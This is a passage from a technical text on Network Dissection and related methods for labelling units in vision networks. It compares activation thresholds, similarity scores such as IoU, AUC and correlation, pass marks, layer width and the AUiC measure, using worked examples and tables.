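| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

An image in the top 0.2 per cent has nearly eight times the average effect, but such images are too few to account for much of the total. The figures don't translate directly to Network Dissection, whose 0.5 per cent is a share of the cells in the maps, not of whole images. Adding up absolute effects may also overstate the role of weak activations, since tiny changes across tens of thousands of images can't cancel out.

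Oikarinen and Weng also found units that respond to different concepts at different activation levels. Unit 136 in the last stage responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. With a tight threshold, it would count as a snow or ski unit, or presumably as a dog unit if the probe dataset contained no snow.

A label based on the top 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations is best read as describing the unit's strongest responses. Even an accurate label may be a poor guide to what the unit contributes to most predictions.

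### Thresholds fitted to each unit

Some researchers let the data determine the threshold. Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) object in *Semantic Bottlenecks* that a fixed share suits some distributions of activations badly. Their street-scene networks had an added layer whose units output only 0 or 1. If such a unit outputs 1 for 3 per cent of cells, the cut-off for the top 0.5 per cent is 1. No activation exceeds that, so the mask is empty. If the rule were "at or above the cut-off", the mask would include all 3 per cent.

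With default settings, Network Dissection assigned a concept to 4 of the 25 units in one layer. Losch and colleagues assigned concepts to 20 of them by searching for the best threshold for each pair of unit and concept. They also used a different similarity score, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

Fitted thresholds remove the limit on IoU, because a unit can be on in 30 per cent of the pixels when the concept covers 30 per cent. But choosing the threshold only to maximise IoU would be a mistake, because a unit whose threshold is low enough to be on everywhere has an IoU equal to $p$, the fraction of pixels the concept covers. Every unit could therefore score at least 0.30 for this concept.

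Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, avoid this in their study of networks that generate images. For each unit and concept, they choose the threshold that maximises the information quality ratio:

$$t_{k,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(M_t; L_c)}{H(M_t, L_c)}$$

Here $M_t$ is the unit's mask at threshold $t$ and $L_c$ is the concept's mask. $I$ measures how much knowing one mask reduces uncertainty about the other, and $H$ is the total uncertainty about both. A mask that is on everywhere provides no information about the concept, so its ratio is zero. The threshold is chosen on a separate validation set, which keeps it from overfitting the images used for scoring. The drawback is that a unit's mask now varies with the concept. The unit may be on in 1 per cent of pixels when scored for "horse" and in 20 per cent when scored for "brown".

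### Choosing and reporting τ

τ = 0.005 is the obvious choice for a count meant to be comparable with earlier work. Any other value should be well below the pass mark, so that common concepts cannot pass by chance. It also helps to calculate the limits on $p$ and report how many concepts on the list lie outside them. For example, if 300 of 1,197 concepts cannot pass at the chosen τ, the layer has been tested for only 897.

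The main safeguard is to repeat the count at threshold settings of 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, with the same images and pass mark. The analyst needs to compute the activation maps only once, and can report the number of passing units and unique detectors at each setting, broken down by category. The breakdown matters as much as the total because the total can stay the same while colour detectors replace object detectors.

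For individual units, the sweep should record the best label at each τ, along with its highest possible and chance scores. A unit labelled "horse" from 0.0025 to 0.02 has a more dependable label than one labelled "horse" only at 0.005. If the label changes to "brown" at 0.04, the analyst can check whether brown fills a larger share of the unit's region or whether only the mask has grown. Losch and colleagues summarise this kind of stability in one number by comparing a unit's average score over all thresholds with its score at the best one.

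To compare networks, the analyst needs to run the same sweep on each one, and the ranking is more convincing if it holds at every reasonable τ. The report should also state whether the analyst set the cut-off before or after enlarging the maps, whether values equal to the cut-off count as on, and whether the layer has negative activations. If it does, repeating the count with the signs reversed would show which units respond to a concept by becoming strongly negative.

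## Choosing the similarity score

After setting the threshold, the analyst knows where a unit is on and where a concept is present, and needs a single number for how similar the two are. Network Dissection uses IoU. Later papers use many other scores, often without giving a reason. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* compares 18 of them and reports that most can fail to detect a label that is far too broad or narrow.

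### The candidate scores

Every score compares two lists. One gives the unit's activation on each input. The other gives 1 for each input that contains the concept and 0 for the rest. An input can be a whole image or, as in Network Dissection, a single pixel. Let $A$ be the set of inputs on which the unit is on, and $C$ the set of inputs that contain the concept. Four scores depend only on the sizes of these sets and their overlap:

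$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}$$

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap C|}{|A| + |C|}$$

Recall is the share of the unit's active inputs that contain the concept. Precision is the share of the concept's inputs on which the unit is active. F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU. An IoU threshold of 0.04 is equivalent to an F1 threshold of 0.077.

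The other main scores are less compact.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of inputs on which unit and concept are both present or both absent |
| Unit AUC | Chance that an input with the unit on has a higher concept value than an input with the unit off |
| Concept AUC | Chance that an input with the concept activates the unit more than an input without it |
| Average precision (AUPRC) | Average, over the unit's active inputs, of the precision reached when inputs are ranked by concept value |
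| Correlation | How closely activation and concept value rise and fall together, from −1 to 1 |
| Mean activation difference | Average activation with the concept minus average activation without it |

Both kinds of AUC count ties as half, and guessing scores 0.5. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* calls them "AUC" and "inverse AUC".

Some papers swap the meanings of "recall" and "precision". The definitions above treat the unit's behaviour as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. An analyst can just as well treat the concept as the truth and the unit as a detector of it, which swaps the two names. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses the first convention, while *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, by the same three researchers in the same year, uses the second.

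### A unit that responds to pets

A small example in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows what each score can miss. A unit is tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It activates only for the dogs and the cat, so the correct label is "pet". The paper's table gives recall, precision and IoU, and accuracy can be calculated from the same counts.

| Label | Images with label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Accuracy |
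|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| cat | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| pet | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 |
| animal | 6 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU. Recall also gives "animal" a perfect score, because every image that activates the unit shows an animal. Precision also gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores, because the unit is on for every dog and every cat.

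In a common kind of human study, raters look only at the images that activate a unit most and judge whether a label fits. This in effect measures recall, which is why Bau and colleagues' test was lenient towards broad labels.

"Pet" also has the highest accuracy here, but only because the unit is on for half of the images. Real units are on much less often, and real concepts appear in far fewer images.

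### Deleting and adding labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* turns the example into two tests that can be run without knowing what the words mean. Both start with a unit and its correct concept, then change which inputs are labelled with that concept. A good score should fall in both tests. The missing-labels test deletes each of the concept's labels with a probability of one half, which imitates a concept that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random inputs until it is about twice as common, which imitates a concept that is too broad.

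The researchers rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the share of units for which it fell by more than 0.001. They averaged the results over eight settings, which included image classifiers, networks that predict bird attributes, and language models.

| Score | Falls when labels are deleted | Falls when labels are added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
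| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Unit AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Concept AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90 per cent of units in both tests and in simulations with units that matched their concept perfectly. Five of the 18 scores passed: IoU, F1, AUPRC, correlation and cosine similarity, which is closely related to correlation.

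Deleting labels at random leaves precision the same on average, because it removes equal shares of the overlap and of the concept. Chance still moves each unit's precision slightly up or down. Precision therefore falls for roughly half of the units, which is why a result near 50 per cent does not mean that a score is half right.

### Why rare concepts cause most failures

Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 100,000 images, and a unit is on for exactly those 100. Every score is then 1. The next table gives the scores if we remove 50 of the concept's 100 labels, or if we instead add 100 wrong ones.

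| Score | 50 labels left | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Precision | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| Unit AUC | 0.750 | 0.9995 |
| Concept AUC | 0.9997 | 0.750 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9995 | 0.500 |
| IoU | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Correlation | 0.707 | 0.707 |

Accuracy hardly changes because it also counts the 99,800 or more images where the unit is off and the label is absent. Unit AUC hardly changes when there are extra labels, because they fall on a small fraction of the 99,900 images that do not activate the unit. Concept AUC and the mean activation difference hardly change when labels are missing. IoU excludes images where the unit is off and the label is absent, so it halves however rare the concept is.

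Accuracy would pass both tests easily if the concept were present in half of the images, because it would drop to 0.75 in the missing-labels test and to 0.5 or less in the other. In the experiments, each ImageNet class is present in 0.1 per cent of the images, and deleting labels lowered accuracy for none of the units in an ImageNet classifier's final layer. The bird attributes are each present in at least 5 per cent of images, and deleting labels lowered accuracy for 87 per cent of the units in one network and all of the units in another. Recall and precision, by contrast, fail at any base rate.

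Even a sound score can fail if computed on the wrong images. Some studies of language models save effort by measuring correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs. With 25 of each, correlation fell for only 60 per cent of units in the extra-labels test. If one input in a thousand has been given a wrong label, a random sample of 25 has about a 2.5 per cent chance of including such an input.

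Using the whole dataset is expensive when people supply the labels. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that measuring correlation for one unit and one label costs about $600 with three raters. Their raters were also wrong about 13 per cent of the time, so false marks far outnumber true ones when a concept is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues cut the cost about 150-fold by showing raters the most informative images more often, correcting for this in the calculation, and accounting for how likely each answer was to be wrong.

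### What passing the tests leaves open

The average for IoU does not show its failure in the final layer of a scene classifier, where deleting labels lowered the score for only 57 per cent of units. A threshold that was too tight for the concept could cause this. Suppose a unit is on in 0.5 per cent of pixels, all of them inside a concept that covers 30 per cent. Its IoU is 0.5/30 = 0.0167. Deleting half of the labels reduces the overlap to 0.25 per cent of pixels and the union to 15.25 per cent, so the IoU becomes 0.0164. The drop of 0.0003 is too small to count. At Network Dissection's default threshold, IoU would therefore fail the missing-labels test for a concept as large as "wall" or "sky".

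IoU also had an advantage in two of the eight settings, which tested units in hidden layers. Nobody knows the correct labels for these units, so the researchers used the label with the highest IoU for each one, and IoU then passed for nearly every unit. Without these two settings, IoU still passes the missing-labels test, but its average falls from 93.6 to 91.5 per cent.

Real categories are not random sets of images, so the researchers repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier, using narrower and broader terms from WordNet. IoU and correlation still passed. Unit AUC still failed the extra-labels test, but it improved from 17 to 52 per cent, perhaps because a real broader term often adds far more images than random doubling does. Random doubling may therefore overstate how badly some scores handle real labels.

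*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* presents the tests as a minimum requirement. A score that passes can distinguish the right label from a damaged version of it, but might still rank an unrelated label above the right one. The tests also used labels for whole images or words, and mostly thresholds tuned for each score, so they do not validate an IoU over pixels with a fixed threshold of 0.005 and a pass mark of 0.04.

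### Units whose concept is known

A second comparison in the same paper tests whether a score is higher for correct labels than for wrong ones. It uses units whose concept is known, such as the output units of a classifier. The researchers scored every unit against every label, ranked all the pairs together, and measured how consistently the correct pairs came first. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets close to 0.

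The table shows the average over ten settings and the results for one ImageNet classifier. For the last column, the researchers added 400 broader categories, each with its own unit.

| Score | Average | 1,000 classes | Classes and broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 |
| Unit AUC | 0.765 | 0.997 | 0.714 |
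| Concept AUC | 0.757 | 0.942 | 0.812 |
| Accuracy | 0.722 | 0.999 | 0.786 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 |

With 1,000 separate classes, nearly every score does well, including recall. Adding broader categories reduces recall's performance to 0.083, because a unit for one breed of dog has equally high recall for "dog" and "animal". The choice of score therefore matters more when the concept list includes broad categories. Broden has both narrow and broad terms, so it needs a score that works for both.

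Correlation probably does better than IoU because it uses the full range of activations, while IoU needs a threshold. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* points out that no single threshold suits every unit. But when a model supplied the labels for the same classifier and the longer list, correlation (0.703) and IoU (0.699) almost tied, and AUPRC was best (0.751).

Most of these units were trained to match a label. An output unit for "goldfish" activates for goldfish and little else, whereas a unit in a hidden layer may respond weakly to many things or strongly to several. A score that works well for output units could therefore rank labels badly for hidden units, and the researchers advise against relying too heavily on this comparison.

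### The case for AUC

In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) chose concept AUC for their labelling method, INVERT, despite the score's weakness with narrow labels. Concept AUC needs labels only for whole images, requires no activation threshold, works for units that have no activation map, and takes less computing time than comparing masks. INVERT reduces each activation map to a single value, usually the average, and compares images by that value.

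AUC also has a fixed chance level: an unrelated concept scores about 0.5 whether it is common or rare, whereas its expected IoU depends on how much area it covers. Bykov and colleagues worry that the small IoUs reported by Network Dissection could be accidental. Their AUC is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney test, a standard test of whether one group tends to have higher values than another, so they can compute a p-value for it. That p-value is too low when the label was picked as the best of many. If all 1,473 concepts they used (ImageNet classes and broader categories) were unrelated to a unit, about 74 would still pass at the 5 per cent level by chance.

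INVERT correctly named 73.2 per cent of the output units in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, while Network Dissection correctly named 19.2 per cent. But this comparison puts Network Dissection's IoU score at a disadvantage. An output unit has a single value per image, not an activation map, and the concept masks were rectangles drawn around the objects. The test used 20,000 images, or about 20 per class, so at the default threshold each unit was on for 100 images, at least 80 of them from other classes.

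Suppose all 20 images of the right class are among the 100, but the object fills only a fifth of each. The IoU is 4/100 = 0.04. If eight images of a similar class are also among the 100, and its objects fill nine-tenths of each image, the wrong class scores higher, at 7.2/110.8 = 0.065. On two networks that output a real map for each class, the gap between the methods almost disappeared. INVERT scored 98.8 per cent against 95.1 on one, and both methods scored 95.2 on the other.

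A label can also have a high AUC when it has little to do with a unit's strongest responses. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images show a lighthouse, and each of them activates a unit more strongly than 99 per cent of the other images but less strongly than the remaining 1 per cent. The AUC for "lighthouse" is 0.99, yet none of the 999 images that activate the unit most strongly shows a lighthouse.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, explain when this is a fault. They study classifiers in general, but their result applies equally to a unit used as a classifier. Let $t$ be the activation on a random image with the concept, $F(t)$ the share of images without the concept that activate the unit more than $t$, $G(t)$ the same share for all images, and $p$ the concept's base rate. Then

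$$\mathrm{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[F(t)] \qquad \mathrm{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{G(t)}\right]$$

Here AUPRC ranks the images by activation. Dividing by $G(t)$ gives much more weight to errors among the highest activations. In the lighthouse example, $F(t)$ is always 0.01 and $G(t)$ is only slightly larger, so AUPRC is about 0.05.

McDermott and colleagues argue that the rarity of a class is not by itself a reason to prefer AUPRC, and that the choice should depend on which errors matter. This weakens the general objection that AUC is unsuitable for rare concepts. But AUC is a poor choice if a label should name what activates a unit most, because errors among the highest activations then matter most. AUC is easier to defend if a label should describe the whole range of activations.

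AUC has a further weakness when the concept list is long. Bykov and colleagues found that INVERT tends to assign units narrow concepts with few images. A concept with only one image has an AUC of 0.99 if that image ranks 200th out of 20,000. Among 200 unrelated concepts with one image each, about two would score at least that high by chance. INVERT therefore lets the analyst set a minimum base rate. For one unit, raising the minimum from zero to 1 per cent changed the label from three kinds of large vehicle to a broader combination of public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, and lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.82.

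### The case for detection accuracy

*Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) proposes reporting detection accuracy alongside IoU. Detection accuracy is the share of concept-containing images in which the unit's active region overlaps the concept at all. It is a form of precision, in the sense used here, counted over images.

They are concerned with labels that combine several concepts. In one of their examples, a unit's IoU rose from 0.049 to 0.169 as its label grew from "bullring" to a list of ten sports grounds and exclusions. Across four networks, labels of three concepts had a higher IoU than single concepts for almost every unit. This is almost inevitable, since the search is for additions that raise IoU. Detection accuracy was more evenly divided. In a ResNet18, it was higher with the single concept for 56 per cent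 of units and with the combination for 43 per cent.

Makinwa and colleagues also report that detection accuracy is more closely related than IoU to whether the network classifies images correctly. For single concepts, on images where the unit was active and the concept was present, detection accuracy had a correlation of 0.58 with the network's accuracy, compared with 0.04 for IoU. They did not control for other properties of the concepts, such as size, that could affect both figures.

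Detection accuracy is useful for labels that cover whole images. The stove unit that was on in 6 of every 100 kitchen pixels had an IoU of only 0.06 for "kitchen", but its detection accuracy was 1 because it was on in every kitchen. It would also be 1 for any narrower kind of kitchen, because detection accuracy, like precision, doesn't penalise labels that are too narrow. When Makinwa and colleagues used detection accuracy to choose labels, 438 of 512 units got a single concept, and the link to the network's accuracy weakened. It worked better as a rule for when to stop adding concepts.

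The name has since changed meaning. La Rosa and colleagues use "detection accuracy" for the share of a concept's pixels on which the unit is on, and call the version based on images "samples coverage". They recommend several scores together because each has a weak spot. La Rosa and Gilpin still report the pixel version beside IoU, along with activation coverage, which is recall counted over pixels. These two figures determine IoU:

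$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{recall}} + \frac{1}{\text{precision}} - 1$$

The reverse is not true. An IoU of 0.05 could come from a label that is too broad, like "chair" for the chair-leg unit, or too narrow, and only the separate figures show which.

### Ranking labels and counting units

To choose the best label for one unit, the similarity score only has to rank the right label above the others. The evidence favours correlation for this, with AUPRC and IoU as reasonable alternatives. Counting labelled units requires more of the score, because a single pass mark has to mean the same thing for every unit, concept and network.

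The known-concept comparison ranks the pairs from all the units together, so a score does well only if one cut-off can separate right labels from wrong ones across a whole layer. But because each setting contains a single network, the comparison does not show that a cut-off chosen for one network would work for another.

One obstacle is that the size of a concept limits the highest IoU a unit can reach. The next table compares that limit with the limits of two other scores, again for a unit that is on in 0.5 per cent of pixels.

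| Share of pixels with the concept | IoU | Correlation after thresholding | Concept AUC without a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.02 | 0.11 | 1 |

IoU penalises a mismatch in size most heavily, and correlation penalises it more mildly. A size mismatch does not limit AUC, so concepts of any size can reach a pass mark of 0.9. However, AUC cannot rule out labels that are too narrow, so a count based on it would include many of them.

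Differences between networks also make some scores hard to compare. If two networks have the same unit, except that one's activations are the squares of the other's, the images have the same order in both. AUC and thresholded IoU therefore stay the same, but correlation and the mean activation difference change because they use the activations' actual values. Cosine similarity is even more sensitive. Adding 1 to all the activations of a set of bird-attribute units cut its result in the known-concept comparison from 0.90 to 0.04, although a later layer could cancel such a shift completely.

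The choice of similarity score can determine the result of a comparison. Bykov and colleagues labelled units in two layers of a ResNet18 trained on scenes, using single concepts and the ADE20k part of Broden.

| | Average IoU | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, labels chosen by IoU | 0.058 | 0.837 |
| Layer 4, labels chosen by AUC | 0.006 | 0.896 |
| Layer 3, labels chosen by IoU | 0.012 | 0.555 |
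| Layer 3, labels chosen by AUC | 0.001 | 0.883 |

When labels are chosen by the same score used to measure the match, layer 4 matches the concepts almost five times as well as layer 3 by IoU, but the layers are nearly equal by AUC. Layer 4's average IoU is above Network Dissection's threshold for a detector and layer 3's is well below it, so a count by IoU would find many detectors in layer 4 and few in layer 3. The AUCs may be close only because almost any unit has a high AUC for some rare concept. Scoring randomly shuffled activations in the same way would help to test this.

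The two scores can also give the same unit different labels. In layer 3, IoU labels unit 205 "car", while AUC labels it "ocean". Ocean photographs are among those with the highest average activation, but the IoU for "ocean" is 0, probably because the unit responds moderately across the whole picture without ever exceeding its threshold.

IoU remains the practical choice for a count comparable with earlier ones, provided that the analyst also reports recall and precision for the passing units. Repeating the count with a score that has different weaknesses is a stronger check than using a closely related score such as F1. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), for example, reports mean activation, AUC and correlation for each label, and notes that mean activation does not show whether a unit is specific to the concept. Each score needs its own pass mark, or a summary over all possible pass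 marks. Each also needs enough images to be reliable, and *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* shows that AUC takes more images to stabilise when a concept is rare. If IoU and AUC rank two networks differently, the analyst should report both rankings and examine the units that pass on only one score.

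## Setting the pass mark and testing the count against baselines

Once every unit has a best-matching concept and a score, the analyst sets a pass mark, which is the score a unit needs to count as a detector. Bau and colleagues require an IoU above 0.04, a number they did not derive from the data or from human judgements. They state that changing the mark changes the number of detectors in each network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable, although they print no counts at other marks. If they are right, the counts can be used to compare networks, even though a single network's count means little on its own.

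### What a score of 0.04 requires

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* objects that the pass mark is surprisingly low and unexplained. It adds that even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 0.30, so units and concepts match "only to 30%".

This reading is too harsh, because two regions of equal size that share half their area have an IoU of only 0.33. A difference in size between the concept and the unit's active area also limits the score. If a concept covers 1.5 per cent of the pixels and the unit is on in 0.5 per cent, the highest possible IoU is 0.33, so a score of 0.30 would be close to the maximum.

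For a pass mark $m$, the overlap $o$ between a unit and a concept has to reach

$$o = \frac{m(\tau + p)}{1 + m}$$

where τ is again the share of pixels with the unit on and $p$ the share with the concept. Dividing $o$ by τ gives the share of the unit's active region that must lie inside the concept. The table shows this share at the default settings.

| Pixels with the concept | Share of the unit's region needed | Share expected by chance | Ratio |
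|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4.2% | 0.05% | 85 |
| 0.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 15 |
| 5% | 42% | 5% | 8 |
| 10% | 81% | 10% | 8 |

A unit that passes therefore overlaps with its concept at least eight times as much as an unrelated unit would, but it can still be a poor detector. If lamps cover 0.5 per cent of the pixels, a "lamp" unit can pass with 92 per cent of its active region outside the lamps. Some of that outside area may be blur around the lamps, since the activation maps are coarse, but a unit that responds mostly to something else could also pass.

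A unit is unlikely to pass the mark by chance, but it can pass with a label that describes it poorly. The mark is also much stricter for large concepts than for small ones. Raters seem to have accepted more of AlexNet's labels than pass at 0.04, so their judgements do not suggest that the mark is too lenient overall.

### How the mark changes a comparison

The natural reply to the objection is that only relative counts matter. Average scores lie so close to 0.04, however, that a small change in the mark can greatly change the size of a difference. La Rosa and colleagues ran Network Dissection with ADE20k and found a mean best IoU of 0.05 for a ResNet18 and 0.03 for an AlexNet, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.02. If the scores followed a bell curve, these shares of the units would pass:

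| Pass mark | AlexNet | ResNet18 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 69% | 84% | 1.2 |
| 0.04 | 31% | 63% | 2.0 |
| 0.06 | 7% | 37% | 5.5 |

The ranking stays the same, as Bau and colleagues would expect, but the ResNet18's lead ranges from a fifth more units to more than five times as many. Real scores probably have a longer upper tail than a bell curve, which would make the ratio less extreme at high pass marks. Even when the ranking holds, a statement such as "twice as many interpretable units" depends on the pass mark.

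Changing the pass mark can also change which of two sets of matches has the higher count, if one contains many middling scores and the other a few high ones. The 123 units that passed on both ADE20k and Pascal in the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues are an example. The two sets of matches come from the same network but different probe datasets, and the paper's supplement lists their scores. Recounting them at two higher pass marks gives the following counts.

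| Pass mark | Units passing on ADE20k | Units passing on Pascal | Units passing on both | Different labels, ADE20k | Different labels, Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 123 | 123 | 123 | 57 | 45 |
| 0.08 | 30 | 48 | 11 | 23 | 19 |
| 0.10 | 17 | 31 | 3 | 13 | 15 |

ADE20k yields more distinct labels than Pascal at pass marks of 0.04 and 0.08, but fewer at 0.10. A ranking by unique detectors can therefore depend on the pass mark. This does not refute the claim by Bau and colleagues, which concerns networks tested on the same images.

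The supplement leaves out units that passed the 0.04 mark on only one dataset, so the figures of 17 and 31 are minimums for the whole layer of 512 units. The figure of 3 is complete, because any unit above 0.10 on both datasets is also above 0.04 on both.

Those three units are 454 ("car"), 484 ("water") and 500 ("sofa"), and each has the same label on both datasets. Raising the mark to 0.10 therefore removes the contradictory labels, but it also removes most of the matching ones. Of the 24 units that received exactly the same word on both datasets at 0.04, 21 fail at 0.10 on at least one dataset.

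### The advantage of wide layers

The number of units in a layer also affects the count. Zhou and colleagues rank the architectures by unique detectors, from most to fewest, as ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The last convolutional layer has 2,048 units in the ResNet they tested, 512 in VGG and 256 in AlexNet. When they divide the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG comes first, which fits their warning that the count may favour large networks.

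To see how strong this effect could be, suppose that 40 per cent of units pass in every layer and that each passing unit is equally likely to match any of 100 concepts.

| Units in the layer | Passing units | Expected unique detectors | Unique detectors per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 102 | 64 | 0.25 |
| 512 | 205 | 87 | 0.17 |
| 768 | 307 | 95 | 0.12 |
| 2,048 | 819 | 100 | 0.05 |

The first row reproduces the 102 units and 64 concepts on MIT CSAIL's list for AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The units are equally good in every row, yet the widest layer has over 50% more unique detectors than the narrowest, and only a fifth as many per unit. Neither the number of unique detectors nor the number per unit is a fair way to compare layers of different widths.

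Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width directly by removing AlexNet's fully connected layers, widening its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and training the network on scenes. The wider network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard one but had many more unique detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not add significantly more. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts would not help it classify scenes. The limit could also lie in Broden, because once a layer has matched most of the dataset's concepts that it can match, additional units will mostly repeat them.

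An analyst can reduce the advantage of width by comparing random subsets of equal size. Let a layer have $K$ units, of which $m_c$ are labelled with concept $c$. A random subset of $n$ units then has an expected number of unique detectors of

$$\sum_c \left[1 - \binom{K-m_c}{n} \Big/ \binom{K}{n}\right]$$

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* mentions that as many as 37 units in a ResNet match "airplane". A random subset of 256 out of 2,048 units would have about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of these, but only a 12.5 per cent chance of including the detector for a concept that has just one. Such a subset is not equivalent to a network trained with only 256 units, which might have learned to use them differently.

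### Averaging over pass marks

Losch and colleagues propose a measure that needs no single pass mark, the area under the inspectability curve (AUiC). They argue that Network Dissection gives "a false sense of security" when every unit passes, because a unit needs an IoU of only 0.04 to pass. The AUiC is 0 when no unit matches a concept and 1 only when every unit matches one perfectly.

The first step is to replace IoU with a balanced version. This averages the IoU of the areas where unit and concept are present with the IoU of the areas where they are absent:

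$$B_{k,c} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sum_x |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum_x |M_k \cup L_c|} + \frac{\sum_x |\overline{M}_k \cap \overline{L}_c|}{\sum_x |\overline{M}_k \cup \overline{L}_c|}\right)$$

The bars mark the pixels outside each mask. For each pair of unit and concept, Losch and colleagues use the activation threshold that gives the highest $B_{k,c}$. They then keep each unit's best concept, with score $B_k$. Finally, they find the fraction of units that pass at every mark ξ from 0.5 to 1, and compute the area under that curve:

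$$\mathrm{AUiC} = \frac{2}{K}\int_{0.5}^{1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[B_k \geq \xi]\, d\xi$$

The integral is simpler than it looks. A unit with a score of 0.6 passes at every mark from 0.5 to 0.6, so it adds 0.1 to the integral, which the factor 2 turns into 0.2. The measure is therefore an average:

$$\mathrm{AUiC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\, 2B_k - 1)$$

Four units with scores of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.95 contribute 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, which average to an AUiC of 0.30. Four units that all score 0.65 also give 0.30. The AUiC alone therefore doesn't show whether there is one excellent detector or four moderate ones, but the curve does.

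Starting at 0.5 makes sense because a useless unit scores roughly that for a rare concept. A unit that is never on has a first term of 0 and a second term of nearly 1, since the concept is absent almost everywhere. An unrelated unit has an expected score of at most 0.5, regardless of the unit's size or the concept's size.

Losch and colleagues want their measure to be independent of the concept's area, but it still partly depends on it. In the next table, each unit's active region covers half of its concept, and half of that region lies inside the concept.

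| | Small concept | Large concept |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels with the concept | 1% | 30% |
| Pixels with the unit on | 1% | 30% |
| Overlap | 0.5% | 15% |
| IoU | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| IoU of the areas where each is absent | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Balanced score | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Contribution to AUiC | 0.32 | 0 |

The balanced score favours the small concept. This is defensible, because an overlap of half the region is 50 times the chance level for the small concept and less than twice the chance level for the large one. For small concepts, a unit's contribution is almost the same as its IoU. A unit that just passes with an IoU of 0.04 for a concept covering 0.5 per cent of the pixels would contribute about 0.03.

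Losch and colleagues illustrate the correction with four units they had trained to detect known concepts. The trained concept was among the top two labels for all four units by the balanced score but for none by IoU. For a unit trained on hair, the top two labels were "torso" and "painted" by IoU, and "person" and "hair" by the balanced score. For a unit trained on wood, they were "brown" and "painted" by IoU, and "wood" and "floor" by the balanced score.

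The balanced score may not explain the whole difference between the two lists, though. A balanced score of 0.57 for "person" implies an IoU of about 0.14 or more, since the second term cannot exceed 1, but the highest IoU listed for that unit is 0.07, for "torso". The lists must therefore also differ in something else, most likely the activation thresholds.

### What the curve still depends on

Losch and colleagues used AUiC to evaluate bottlenecks, narrow layers that they added to two networks that label street scenes. They trained one kind of bottleneck to detect 70 materials and parts. They trained the other without concept labels, pushing it to turn on only one unit at each position. They scored all the layers on the 19 classes of the street-scene dataset Cityscapes, on 40 parts of those classes, and on 729 Broden concepts.

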